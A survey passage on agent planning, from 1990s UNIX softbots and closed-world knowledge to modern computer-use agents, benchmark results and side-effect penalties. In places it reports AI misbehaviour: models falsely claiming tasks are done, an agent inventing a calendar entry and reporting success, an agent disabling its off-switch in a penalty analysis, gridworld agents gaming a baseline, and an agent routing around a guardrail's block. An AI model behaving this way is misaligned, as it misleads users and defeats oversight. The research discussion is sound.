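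Under the protocol, applications should also not rely on labels alone. In its safety principles, Model Context Protocol (2025) describes tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires the user's explicit consent before an application runs any tool, including one labelled read-only. The project has since set up a group to review the labels, after developers made six proposals to change them. The group is considering, among other ideas, annotations that a tool would supply while it runs, which might help with the tool that runs both `ls` and `rm`.

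When Rodney ran `wc` on a file name, the result depended on the shell's current directory, which the command did not mention. In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, a server could similarly remember what had happened earlier in a session. The July 2026 revision removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument, so anyone checking a call can at least see that it depends on something earlier.

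### Agents that use the screen

Many programs have no commands or tools that an agent can call. *The user interface as an agent environment* (St. Amant and Zettlemoyer, 2000) described agents that operated such programs through the screen and called them ibots, short for "interface softbots".

An ibot's sensors read the pixels on the display. They found edges, divided the screen into regions, and used 80 rules to identify the regions. One rule identified a down arrow as part of a drop-down list if the arrow was on a raised button just to the right of a sunken text box that was wider than it was tall. The effectors moved the mouse and pressed and released its button and the keyboard's keys. The operating system could not distinguish these actions from a person's.

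In the main demonstration, an ibot worked in Adobe Illustrator, an unmodified commercial drawing program. It typed "The Ibot Report" at a chosen place on the page and used the menus to set the size to 24 points and the typeface to Braggadocio. The user then changed both by hand. When the user restarted the ibot with a new goal, it examined the altered text and drew a box of a suitable size beside it. The system could read only one typeface and did not scroll well through documents.

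St. Amant and Zettlemoyer argued that graphical programs suit planners because designers try to make them easy for people to use. A well-designed program shows the information a user needs, waits for her to act, and responds to the same action in the same way each time. They acknowledged exceptions, such as games and notices of new mail. They also noted that revealing off-screen information takes an action. To see what is on the clipboard, for example, a user can briefly change the document by pasting the contents into it and then undoing the paste.

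The ibot still had a planner and handwritten schemas. The schema for selecting an object specified that this deselects every other object. The schema for choosing a menu item was much less informative, because its only effect was that the chosen action had been applied to whatever was selected. The planner could therefore distinguish "Cut" from "24 point" only by name, although one removes the text and the other enlarges it.

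Today's computer-use agents also work without the schemas. The model receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a point on the screen, and receives another screenshot showing the result. This lets an agent use programs that nobody has described for it, which is a large practical advantage over Rodney. The model has also learned a good deal about software from its training, so it will usually predict that a button marked "Delete" deletes something, but it has less basis for predicting what a button marked "Continue" will do.

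However, the action itself contains almost no information about its effects. A click that opens a menu and a click that sends a payment are both specified only by a position on the screen. If a message pops up after the agent takes its screenshot, the click can land on the message instead of the intended button. The agent also loses the protection against the core-dump mistake, because no `observe` label separates finding a thing from creating it. An agent that can't find a calendar entry called "Budget review" could create one and report that the meeting is in the calendar.

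A schema can also be wrong or incomplete, but other people can read and correct it, and a simple program can use it to enforce a rule. If a user forbids Rodney to delete files, the planner can reject any command whose schema lists a deletion among its effects. To enforce the same rule on an agent that clicks buttons on a screen, a safety program would have to work out from a picture of the screen what the button does, and it could make the same mistake as the agent.

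## From a request to a series of actions

A schema describes one command, but most requests take several, and the user rarely specifies which. Etzioni and Weld illustrated this with a request that a human assistant would find easy: "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The request leaves open whether there is a Mitchell at CMU, which Mitchell the user means, which files are the budget memos, and whether to send them by e-mail, fax or some other route.

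### Finding Mitchell

The Internet Softbot took requests through forms because it did not read English. The user picked a form from a menu and filled it in by e-mail, in the Mosaic web browser or in a window on her screen. The form for sending a document had fields for the recipient's name and institution and a description of the documents. It also let her exclude any file containing the word "draft", a condition that isn't in the English sentence.

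The softbot then translated the form into a logical goal. In simplified notation, the goal for this request was:

for every file d: memo(d) ∧ subject(d, "budget") ∧ ¬contains(d, "draft") → delivered(d, obj341)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". So the goal requires every budget memo that isn't a draft to be delivered to `obj341`, the softbot's internal label for one particular person, but doesn't specify how.

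The softbot had to act to find out who `obj341` was before it had a complete goal to plan for. Suppose it already had a record of one Mitchell at CMU. If it treated every missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption), it would conclude that this was the right person and could send the memos to the wrong Mitchell.

The softbot ran `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, a command that looks up people at another site, and recorded every Mitchell it found. If there were several, it asked the user to choose. It also recorded that its list of Mitchells at CMU was complete, so it would not have to look them up again. It could not yet use context to guess which Mitchell the user meant, such as a message the user had just received from one of them.

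The planner then had to choose how to deliver the memos. E-mail requires an address, which the planner might first have to find. A memo with figures should go as PostScript, which describes finished pages, rather than as LaTeX source. Etzioni and Weld add that if Mitchell is out of town or the memos are confidential, the softbot must make sure they arrive promptly and securely. This is harder than choosing a format because the goal above contains nothing about secrecy or deadlines.

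When a direct route failed, the planner looked for an indirect one. If it could not find a graduate student's phone number, it found out who shared the student's office and looked up that person's number. This worked because somebody had given the softbot a rule that office-mates share a telephone.

### Knowing that a list is complete

The softbot's record that its database contains every Mitchell at CMU is local closed-world knowledge, like its record that a directory listing is complete. Golden and colleagues write LCW(Φ) to mean that every true instance of the description Φ is in the softbot's database. Here Φ is "a person named Mitchell at CMU". The softbot can therefore infer that anyone its database doesn't list as a Mitchell at CMU is not one, but the record doesn't show how many Mitchells there are at other universities.

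Etzioni and Weld's 1995 survey gives an example with flights. After the softbot queries SABRE, an airline reservation system, it can conclude that it knows the price of every flight between two cities. If the user then adds that the airline must be United, the softbot can answer from its records, because a complete list of flights includes all the United ones. Etzioni and Weld describe two kinds of news that would make it withdraw the conclusion and gather more information:

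- A fare has gone up, but the softbot does not know which one. Any of its stored prices could now be wrong.
- An airline has added a flight. The softbot's list now lacks a flight, and it may not know the price.

Golden and colleagues call these cases information loss and domain growth. Removing something doesn't cause this problem. When a file leaves a directory, for example, the softbot still has the length of every remaining file.

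The softbot could withdraw a conclusion only if it learned that something had changed, which is one reason its beliefs also had expiry times. It also relied on each command's schema to judge whether its information was complete. The schema for `ls -a` correctly described the command as revealing every file in a directory. But if CMU's directory left out staff who had no computer account, a schema that described `finger` as revealing everyone would make the softbot wrongly certain that it knew of all the staff.

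Local closed-world knowledge also saved a lot of work. If a softbot has queried Alaska Airlines for a flight under $80 and found none, it should stop looking for cheap Alaska flights. Without a record that the airline's answer was complete, it would keep querying every travel agent it could find, some of them more than once.

Golden and colleagues tested the effect of local closed-world knowledge on two sets of UNIX file problems. The first had 22 problems, of which only 13 had a solution. With the knowledge, the softbot ran 55 commands and used 109 seconds of processor time. Without it, the softbot ran 724 commands, used 966 seconds, and failed to finish eight problems within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. The difference was smaller in the second set, where all 14 problems had a solution. There the softbot ran 55 commands with the knowledge and 140 without it. Much of the benefit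 therefore seems to come from stopping early when a problem has no solution. The softbot also kept what it learned from one problem to the next, which probably helped, but this would help less if a user's files changed between requests.

### Rodney's loop

A planner needs three things, according to Weld (1994), in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*: a description of the world, a goal, and a description of the possible actions. Rodney, the group's UNIX softbot, lacked much of the first. Etzioni and colleagues considered three ways around this:

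- Prepare a plan for every contingency. This is hard when nobody can list the contingencies in advance, as when someone logs in to an unfamiliar machine and doesn't know what directories it has.
- Assume the missing facts and make a new plan if they turn out to be wrong. This is reasonable for a file's permissions, but not when the request is to find out where a file is.
- Gather information while planning. They chose this for Rodney.

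Rodney's planner was a modified version of SNLP, a planner by David Rosenblitt and David McAllester, the researcher whose e-mail address the Internet Softbot looked for in an earlier example. An SNLP plan contains goals, steps, any constraints on the order of the steps, and links that record which step achieves which goal. A goal is "open" until something in the plan or the world achieves it. Rodney's version repeated the following loop:

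1. Decide whether to run a step that is already in the plan. If so, run it, update the records with the result, and take the step out of the plan. If the command fails, go to step 4.
2. If no step is to run now, pick an open goal and list the ways to achieve it. It may already be true, or a command may be able to make it true. Adding a command to the plan also adds everything the command needs as new open goals.
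3. Look for threats, which are steps that could undo something another step relies on. Resolve each threat, for example by changing the order of the steps.
4. If a goal has no remaining options or a threat has no solution, backtrack: return to the most recent choice that has an untried alternative, and try that.
5. Stop with success when the goals are true in the world and none are open. Stop with failure when there are no alternatives left.

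Suppose two memos are in different directories, and the command for sending a memo works only from that memo's directory. Moving to the second directory too soon would make the command fail for the first memo, so the planner schedules the move after the first memo is sent.

A command can also run without an error and still not achieve its goal. For example, if Rodney needs to be in the root directory (the top of the file system), it may first check whether it is already there. If it isn't, Rodney backtracks and tries another option, such as changing to the root directory.

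Backtracking is safe while the plan exists only in the softbot's memory. Once Rodney has run a command, backtracking changes the plan but does not reverse the command. For example, if Rodney e-mails a memo to the wrong Mitchell, its planner can go back to the point where it chose him, but that Mitchell will still have the memo.

The group later gave the softbot a stronger planner, XII (for "eXecution and Incomplete Information"), which could handle requests about "all" of something. Sometimes XII did not need to know what the things were, since one UNIX command can make every file in a directory readable by a group of users. Otherwise it first obtained a complete list. When asked to get all of the researcher Kambhampati's technical reports that were not already stored locally, XII found his machine, connected to see which reports it held, checked which of them the user already had, and only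 then planned the file transfers. The Mitchell request also needs a complete list, because the softbot has to know that it has found every budget memo.

### What the proofs cover

Etzioni and Weld wrote that modern planning algorithms are provably sound and complete. A sound planner produces only plans that achieve their goal, provided certain assumptions hold. A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists.

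These proofs were for planners that finish the plan before running any of it. Rodney ran commands while still planning, which Etzioni and colleagues say "plays havoc with these formal properties". SNLP leaves the order of steps open for as long as it can, but running a step fixes its place in the order. New files turn up and the state of the system changes during planning, so the planner may miss plans that it would have found with full information from the start. These problems mostly affect completeness, but soundness is also at risk because another user may undo a goal after the planner has treated it as achieved. Golden and colleagues set this problem aside in their analysis of XII by assuming that nothing else changes the world unnoticed.

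They also doubted that "complete" had a clear meaning for a planner that acts. Deleting a file with `rm` while exploring one option can make a previously achievable goal impossible. They illustrate the problem with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. Opening the right door would save him, so by the usual definition a complete planner must produce that plan. But he can only learn which door is right by opening one, and the wrong one kills him. Golden and colleagues left a better definition to future work.

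The working softbot's guarantees were therefore weaker than Etzioni and Weld's summary suggests. Completeness also doesn't limit how long the search takes. To keep the search short, the planner relied on rules that the group could write by hand or generate by machine learning. In 1994 the group reported that efficiency had not been a problem in practice. In their 1995 survey, Etzioni and Weld reported that these search rules, the descriptions of commands and services, and other background information made up about 30% of the softbot's code, more than the planner itself. The prototype still rarely ran for more than a few days between restarts.

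### The loop of a language-model agent

A language-model agent has a simpler loop. The model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one, until it replies that the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps or cost.

This loop has no library of schemas, no list of open goals and no search for threats. The model may write a plan, but nothing in the basic loop checks that the steps would achieve the goal or that a later step won't undo an earlier one. The loop also has no equivalent of LCW. If the agent finds one Mitchell at CMU in the user's address book, it may search the university's directory for others, as a careful assistant would, or it may just send the memos. Rodney's designers could point to the rule that made their softbot check, but a language-model agent has no such rule, so its developer has to test what it does.

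The model also judges when the work is done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. A user still can't treat the model's claim that it has finished as proof that it has.

In exchange, today's agents can attempt a far wider range of tasks than Rodney could with its forty-odd commands, including visa applications, expense claims and video editing.

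### Results on long computer tasks

These agents now do well on short tasks. In August 2026 the top agent completed 90.2% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, most of which take a person no more than a few minutes. That figure comes from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company that makes such agents.

Longer tasks are much harder. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to read the instructions, extract amounts from untidy receipts, match them to e-mails and bank records, and find the employee's details in a previous report. A new e-mail arrives midway and changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only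 by asking the user.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, defines the benchmark's two scores. The full-completion score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so the two scores can differ widely. An agent with an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about half of its tasks.

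In June 2026 the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), nobody updated the official leaderboard between June and early September, so newer figures come mostly from the companies themselves. The table shows some of the newer figures that Steel, an independent tracker, had collected by late November.

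| Agent or model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its maker | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its maker | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its maker | 41.7% | 77.9% |
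| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, its maker | Not listed | 72.6% |

These rows are not a fair ranking. An August release of the benchmark changed the tasks and the grading. Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI used only the offline part of the benchmark. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark, so even Snorkel's tests of other companies' models are not fully independent. Still, several testers found full-completion scores well above June's best, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Even the highest-scoring system fully completed fewer than half of the tasks.

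OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra is also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models are harder to compare with these because OpenAI used a different test. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led by 5.5 percentage points, but this score gives partial credit, and Fable's result left out nine of the 122 tasks.

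OpenAI's figures for its own research work show a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without human help finished 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. These are the company's estimates, and people had to correct mistakes in some of the work that looked finished.

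Long tasks were a major obstacle for the models that XLANG Lab tested in June. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab found that the agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the job as a whole. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

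Some models still fail because they click in the wrong place or take actions unrelated to the current goal. Dong (2026) found this in *OSWorld-Pro*, which graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

Several of the failures that XLANG Lab describes involve things that Rodney's planner and XII tracked explicitly, such as which conditions must stay true, which step depends on which, and whether a list is complete. These failures are only limited evidence that language-model agents need a planner. Simular's Sai, which Steel describes as "neuro-symbolic" (combining a neural network with explicit symbols and rules), adds some support, since it had a high partial score at only $15.70 per task. But Sai completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 5 in Snorkel's test, and the comparison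 does not isolate the effect of the symbolic part. The old planners also worked in a much smaller world, where people had already written down what each command did.

### When a correct plan is a bad plan

Even a perfect planner could choose a plan with harmful side effects, which Etzioni and Weld considered the greatest danger of the softbot. Soundness guarantees that a plan will achieve the goal, but many plans may achieve it, and their side effects can be very different. In their example, a softbot asked to "Reduce disk utilization below 90%" could do so by deleting LaTeX files that the user has no other copy of. The plan would still be sound, because every step would work as its schema predicted and the disk would be less than 90% full.

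The Mitchell request has the same weakness. Its goal is satisfied once every budget memo reaches the right person, even if the softbot sent confidential memos to a shared printer where anyone could read them.

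## Side effects and the conditions an agent must not disturb

In addition to a goal, a softbot needs a description of what it must not damage, so that it can avoid harmful side effects. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed a form of description that a planner could check quickly. The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. His Second Law requires robots to obey people unless this conflicts with the First.

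Besides the disk example, Weld and Etzioni imagined a construction robot with orders to fill a pothole. The robot repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They drew four questions from such cases:

1. How should a designer formalize "harm"? They defined two kinds of condition. A dont-disturb constraint is a condition that the agent may never make false. A restore constraint is one that it may break while working but should re-establish by the end.
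2. How can an agent avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation? They extended the search for threats that planners already carried out.
3. What should an agent do if its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? They ranked dont-disturb constraints above the user's order, and the order above restore constraints.
4. When should an agent stop a person from harming herself? They called this vigilance and only sketched an answer.

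### Alternatives and assumptions

A utility function can represent harm by ranking possible states of the world from better to worse. With a good one, a softbot could tell that losing a thesis is worse than losing an old shopping list. Weld and Etzioni objected that utility functions often turn planning into a search for the best plan, and in the worst case the agent has to examine every plan to find it. They wanted an agent to accept any plan that achieves the goal without breaking a constraint. They acknowledged that their constraints were less expressive than a utility function.

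Weld and Etzioni also considered temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times. With it, an agent could try to prove that each action was harmless before taking it. They called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. Some planners then available could handle goals about time, but they were too slow.

Other researchers preferred agents that react to their surroundings without planning, much as Brooks's robots did. A designer could try to make such an agent safe by engineering its reactions carefully, but would have to do this for every goal the agent might pursue, and again for every user with a different idea of harm.

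To keep their own method fast, Weld and Etzioni made the usual assumptions of classical planning:

- The agent starts with complete and correct information about the world.
- Nothing except the agent changes the world.
- Each action happens all at once and has completely predictable effects.

Like Golden and colleagues, they also required each action schema to list every change that the command makes.

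Weld and Etzioni assumed complete information and a static world, which is odd because their group's UNIX softbot had to plan without complete information on a system that other people were using. They knew this, and named weakening these assumptions as the most important open question. They presented their constraints as an illustration of how one might formalize Asimov's law, without claiming that theirs was the right way. In 1994 the group had not yet implemented the constraints, so it could support them only with definitions and worked examples.

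### The definition

A dont-disturb constraint contains a logical statement C, such as "other users cannot read file f". Replacing f with the name of a particular file gives one instance of C. Logicians call the replacement a substitution and write it θ. Suppose a plan has n steps. W₀ describes the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ describes the world after step j. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if:

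for every θ and every j from 1 to n: if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. In words, every instance of C that was true at the start must still be true after each step. If the planner leaves the order of some steps open, this must hold for every order the plan allows.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a constraint protects the files of someone called Gore from being made readable. If his `.plan` file is already readable when the agent receives the order, the agent may leave it that way, but it may not make any of his other files readable.

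Because of this leniency, dont-disturb constraints cannot conflict with one another. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, because by assumption nothing else changes the world. Rules that require certain conditions to hold can conflict, as when one requires every file to be unreadable and another requires everyone to be able to read a notice. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary set of such rules is consistent. Dont-disturb constraints may still make it impossible to carry out the user's order.

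To stop an agent from changing whether P is true, a user needs two separate constraints, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P). Weld and Etzioni make a small error in one example, where they write that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) does this. That constraint is legal, but by their formula it forbids nothing, since P ∧ ¬P can't be true at the start.

Suppose a user makes the same mistake by writing a single constraint that her files are private and on tape. If a file is private but not yet on tape, the combined condition is false at the start, so the constraint does not stop the softbot from making the file public. Two separate constraints would prevent this.

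### Archive, then delete

Suppose a user orders the softbot to reduce disk use below 90%, and has given it this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition is that f is on tape or still a file on the disk. The user's paper, `paper.tex`, has no backup. It satisfies the condition at the start because it is on the disk, but if the softbot deletes it, both halves will be false.

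Whenever the planner considers adding a command to the plan, it compares the command's effects with every constraint:

1. The planner finds that `rm paper.tex` would free some space.
2. The schema for `rm` lists the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), meaning that `paper.tex` is no longer a file.
3. The planner calculates when this effect would break the constraint. In general, an effect ¬P breaks P ∨ Q if Q is false, which Weld and Etzioni write as violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q. Here Q is written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the result is ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex).
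4. The deletion would therefore break the constraint if `paper.tex` is not on tape. The planner has to deal with this before it can add the command.

If the calculation had returned "false", the effect and the constraint could not have conflicted, and the planner could have added the command immediately. For any other result, the planner has four possible repairs.

| Repair | When it works | Result for `rm paper.tex` |
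|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because `paper.tex` exists |
| Confront | The effect happens only under a certain condition, and the planner can make that condition false first | Fails, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the constraint still holds after the command, despite the effect | Works if the softbot can copy the file to tape |
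| Refuse | Always available: the planner drops the command and looks for another | Not needed if evasion works |

Confrontation would work with a cleanup program that deletes only files nobody has opened for a month, because the softbot could open `paper.tex` first.

To evade the threat, the planner works backwards. The paper must be on tape after `rm` runs, and `rm` does not write to tape, so the paper must already be there. The planner adds `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` as a new goal and finds a command that achieves it. The plan is then to archive the paper and delete it afterwards. The planner also checks the archiving command against the constraints, and its ordinary search for threats covers any later step that might erase the tape too soon.

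If there is no tape drive, the planner backtracks instead of adding `rm paper.tex`. It may find that compressing some files frees enough space. The softbot refuses the user's order only if it finds no safe way to carry it out.

A safe plan may not be the one the user would choose. The planner accepts any plan that satisfies the constraints, so it might archive and delete the paper she is working on today when it could have removed last year's drafts. She would lose no work but would have to retrieve her paper from tape. A utility function could express her preference for removing the old drafts, though searching for the best plan might take much longer.

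The time needed to check one effect list against one constraint grows at most in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of simple statements in the command's effects and c is the number in the constraint once it is in a standard logical form. In the disk example, e is 1 and c is 2. Of the repairs, refusing a command takes constant time, while disavowing an effect takes time proportional to the size of the initial description of the world.

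Finding a safe plan can take far longer than detecting a threat. Refusing a command leaves the planner fewer options, which may speed up the search, but the remaining options may lead to much longer plans, or the search may never end. The threat check can also be too cautious if the planner has not yet decided which file a command will delete. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss other safe ones. Weld and Etzioni believed that correcting this would make the check take exponential time in the worst case.

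### What the constraint misses

Weld and Etzioni do not discuss the following cases, which come from applying their formula to an ordinary UNIX account:

- The softbot empties `paper.tex` without deleting it. The text is gone, but `paper.tex` is still a file, so the softbot has not broken the constraint.
- The softbot starts a long job at midnight, and the user saves a new file half an hour later. Neither half of the condition was true of that file at the start, so the softbot may delete it.
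- The user orders the softbot to delete a worthless core dump that is not on tape. The softbot has to archive it first. If it cannot, it has to refuse.

A stricter constraint could protect the contents of files as well as their existence. The softbot would then have to archive any unarchived file before editing it, even if the user had ordered the edit. The condition about tape would also need to be stricter, because a copy from last month satisfies it even if the user has since rewritten the paper.

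Changing C alone would not generally protect new files, because the formula covers only what was true at the start. An alternative is to require that any instance of C that was true after step j − 1 is still true after step j. This would protect the user's new file, but also any temporary files the softbot had created for itself. Under Weld and Etzioni's assumptions, only the softbot can create files during the job, so their version sensibly lets it delete the files it created.

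A bigger problem is that the formula assumes complete information. If the softbot has not yet looked inside a directory, its description of the world doesn't guarantee that any particular file is there. The "if" half of the formula would then not apply to the files in that directory, so the unchanged formula would not protect them. A version for incomplete information would have to protect anything that might satisfy C at the start.

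Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real-world setting must be incomplete, whether people write it or a machine acquires it. If they are right, better schemas would reduce the problem but could not remove it.

### Measuring side effects

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what somebody thought to include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A reward that depends only on the box implicitly makes the agent indifferent to everything else. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the room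 may contain too many other things to list.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests, among other approaches, penalizing "change to the environment", but it points out problems with the obvious ways to measure change. An agent penalized for any difference from the initial state would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. A designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had been passive, but passivity can be harmful, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. The measurement also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

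They cited the First Law paper as an earlier call to formalize safety, and noted that it dealt mainly with classical planning.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a measure based on which states of the world an agent can still reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and x stands for each of them in turn. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, when the result of each action is certain, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't. The formula therefore gives d as the average loss of reachability. At each step, the agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where the designer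 chooses β.

Suppose a disk has two files, each of which either exists or does not, giving four possible states. If both files exist, a softbot can reach all four states by deleting files. If it deletes one without a backup, it can reach only the two states in which that file is missing, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it deletes both, it can reach only one state, and d is 0.75. If it archives the files to tape first, it can restore them and d is zero, provided that the description of the world leaves out the tape's contents. The measure therefore favours archiving before deleting, even without an explicit rule about backups.

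Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability because an earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases, but in the disk example each deletion adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. The penalty for deleting n independent files is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 after ten deletions, so an eleventh adds almost nothing. The measure also gives an essential paper the same weight as a core dump.

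### Choosing a baseline

If the penalty for side effects uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent may interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it. Since the agent can't undo the eating, the penalty gives it a reason to take the dish off the belt on the way to its own goal. For the same reason, a softbot could try to stop a user from deleting her own files.

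The dont-disturb formula also uses the starting state, so if a user deletes her own unarchived file during a job, the condition becomes false even though the softbot did nothing wrong. Weld and Etzioni avoided this problem only by assuming that nobody else changes anything.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but creates a different problem. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change and keeps incurring a penalty. In the experiments, agents with this baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

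It is better to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. However, this comparison misses delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the agent did nothing further after either acting or not acting, and compared the two futures. In their gridworlds, relative reachability with this correction avoided the failures described above. They called avoiding these failures a "bare minimum" for safety and did not claim to have solved the whole problem.

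*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. In its method, attainable utility preservation, a designer gives the agent extra goals. The method penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The extra goals do not have to include what the designer actually wants, because damage often affects many goals at once. For example, a broken factory machine prevents workers from making any product that requires it.

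Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random. In one of their gridworlds, the agent could push a crate into a corner and get it stuck there. Five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid this. That is encouraging, because nobody had to tell the agent that trapping the crate was bad.

Their method penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without a penalty, because doing so preserves abilities it would lose if someone switched it off. The simplest version still failed an off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead.

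Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns one point per step, and each later point counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. An agent that disables its off switch now can stay on forever and expect 250 points, while one that waits a step can expect 249, because it can still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, only 1, even though the action determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down. Turner and colleagues again solved this by comparing simulated futures, including one in which the agent keeps doing nothing and someone switches it off.

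An excessive penalty causes a different failure. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal square earned the agent its reward but also ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any extra goals. If the penalty's weight was above 1, the penalty for this loss outweighed the reward, and the agent never reached the goal.

Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, which are far simpler than a real computer. Relative reachability averages over every possible state, and a large file system has too many states to list. Random extra goals don't require such a list, but experiments with crates and vases don't show that a handful of these goals would protect a user's files.

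A penalty is also weaker than a prohibition, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that an agent could, for example, break eggs to make an omelette, which a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid. But the same flexibility would let a softbot delete the only copy of a paper if its reward for free disk space were high enough. A dont-disturb constraint would prevent the deletion however much the user wanted the space.

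*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the agent operates and replacing the extra goals with arbitrary scoring functions. The resulting guarantee applies to the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This may be adequate for misfiled documents, but it does little for a user who has lost her only copy of a thesis.

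### Written rules for language-model agents

Much recent work on language-model agents returns to written rules. These agents may not have a planner that can check constraints while choosing steps, so a separate program called a guardrail inspects each proposed action before it runs. The guardrail can block the action, change it, or pass it to a person.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. In one example, the system requires the user's confirmation if the amount of a financial transaction exceeds a threshold. The paper applies the language to agents that run code, agents with physical bodies, and autonomous vehicles.

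A similar rule for the disk example could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Disk example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to delete a file |
| Condition | The file has no backup |
| Enforcement | Stop the deletion and ask the user |

This rule would protect `paper.tex` from `rm`, but like the 1994 constraint, it would not apply if the agent emptied the file instead of deleting it. The rule also only blocks the command, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner could make the deletion safe by adding a step to archive the file. After a block, the model would have to add that step itself, and it might instead try another way to remove the file.

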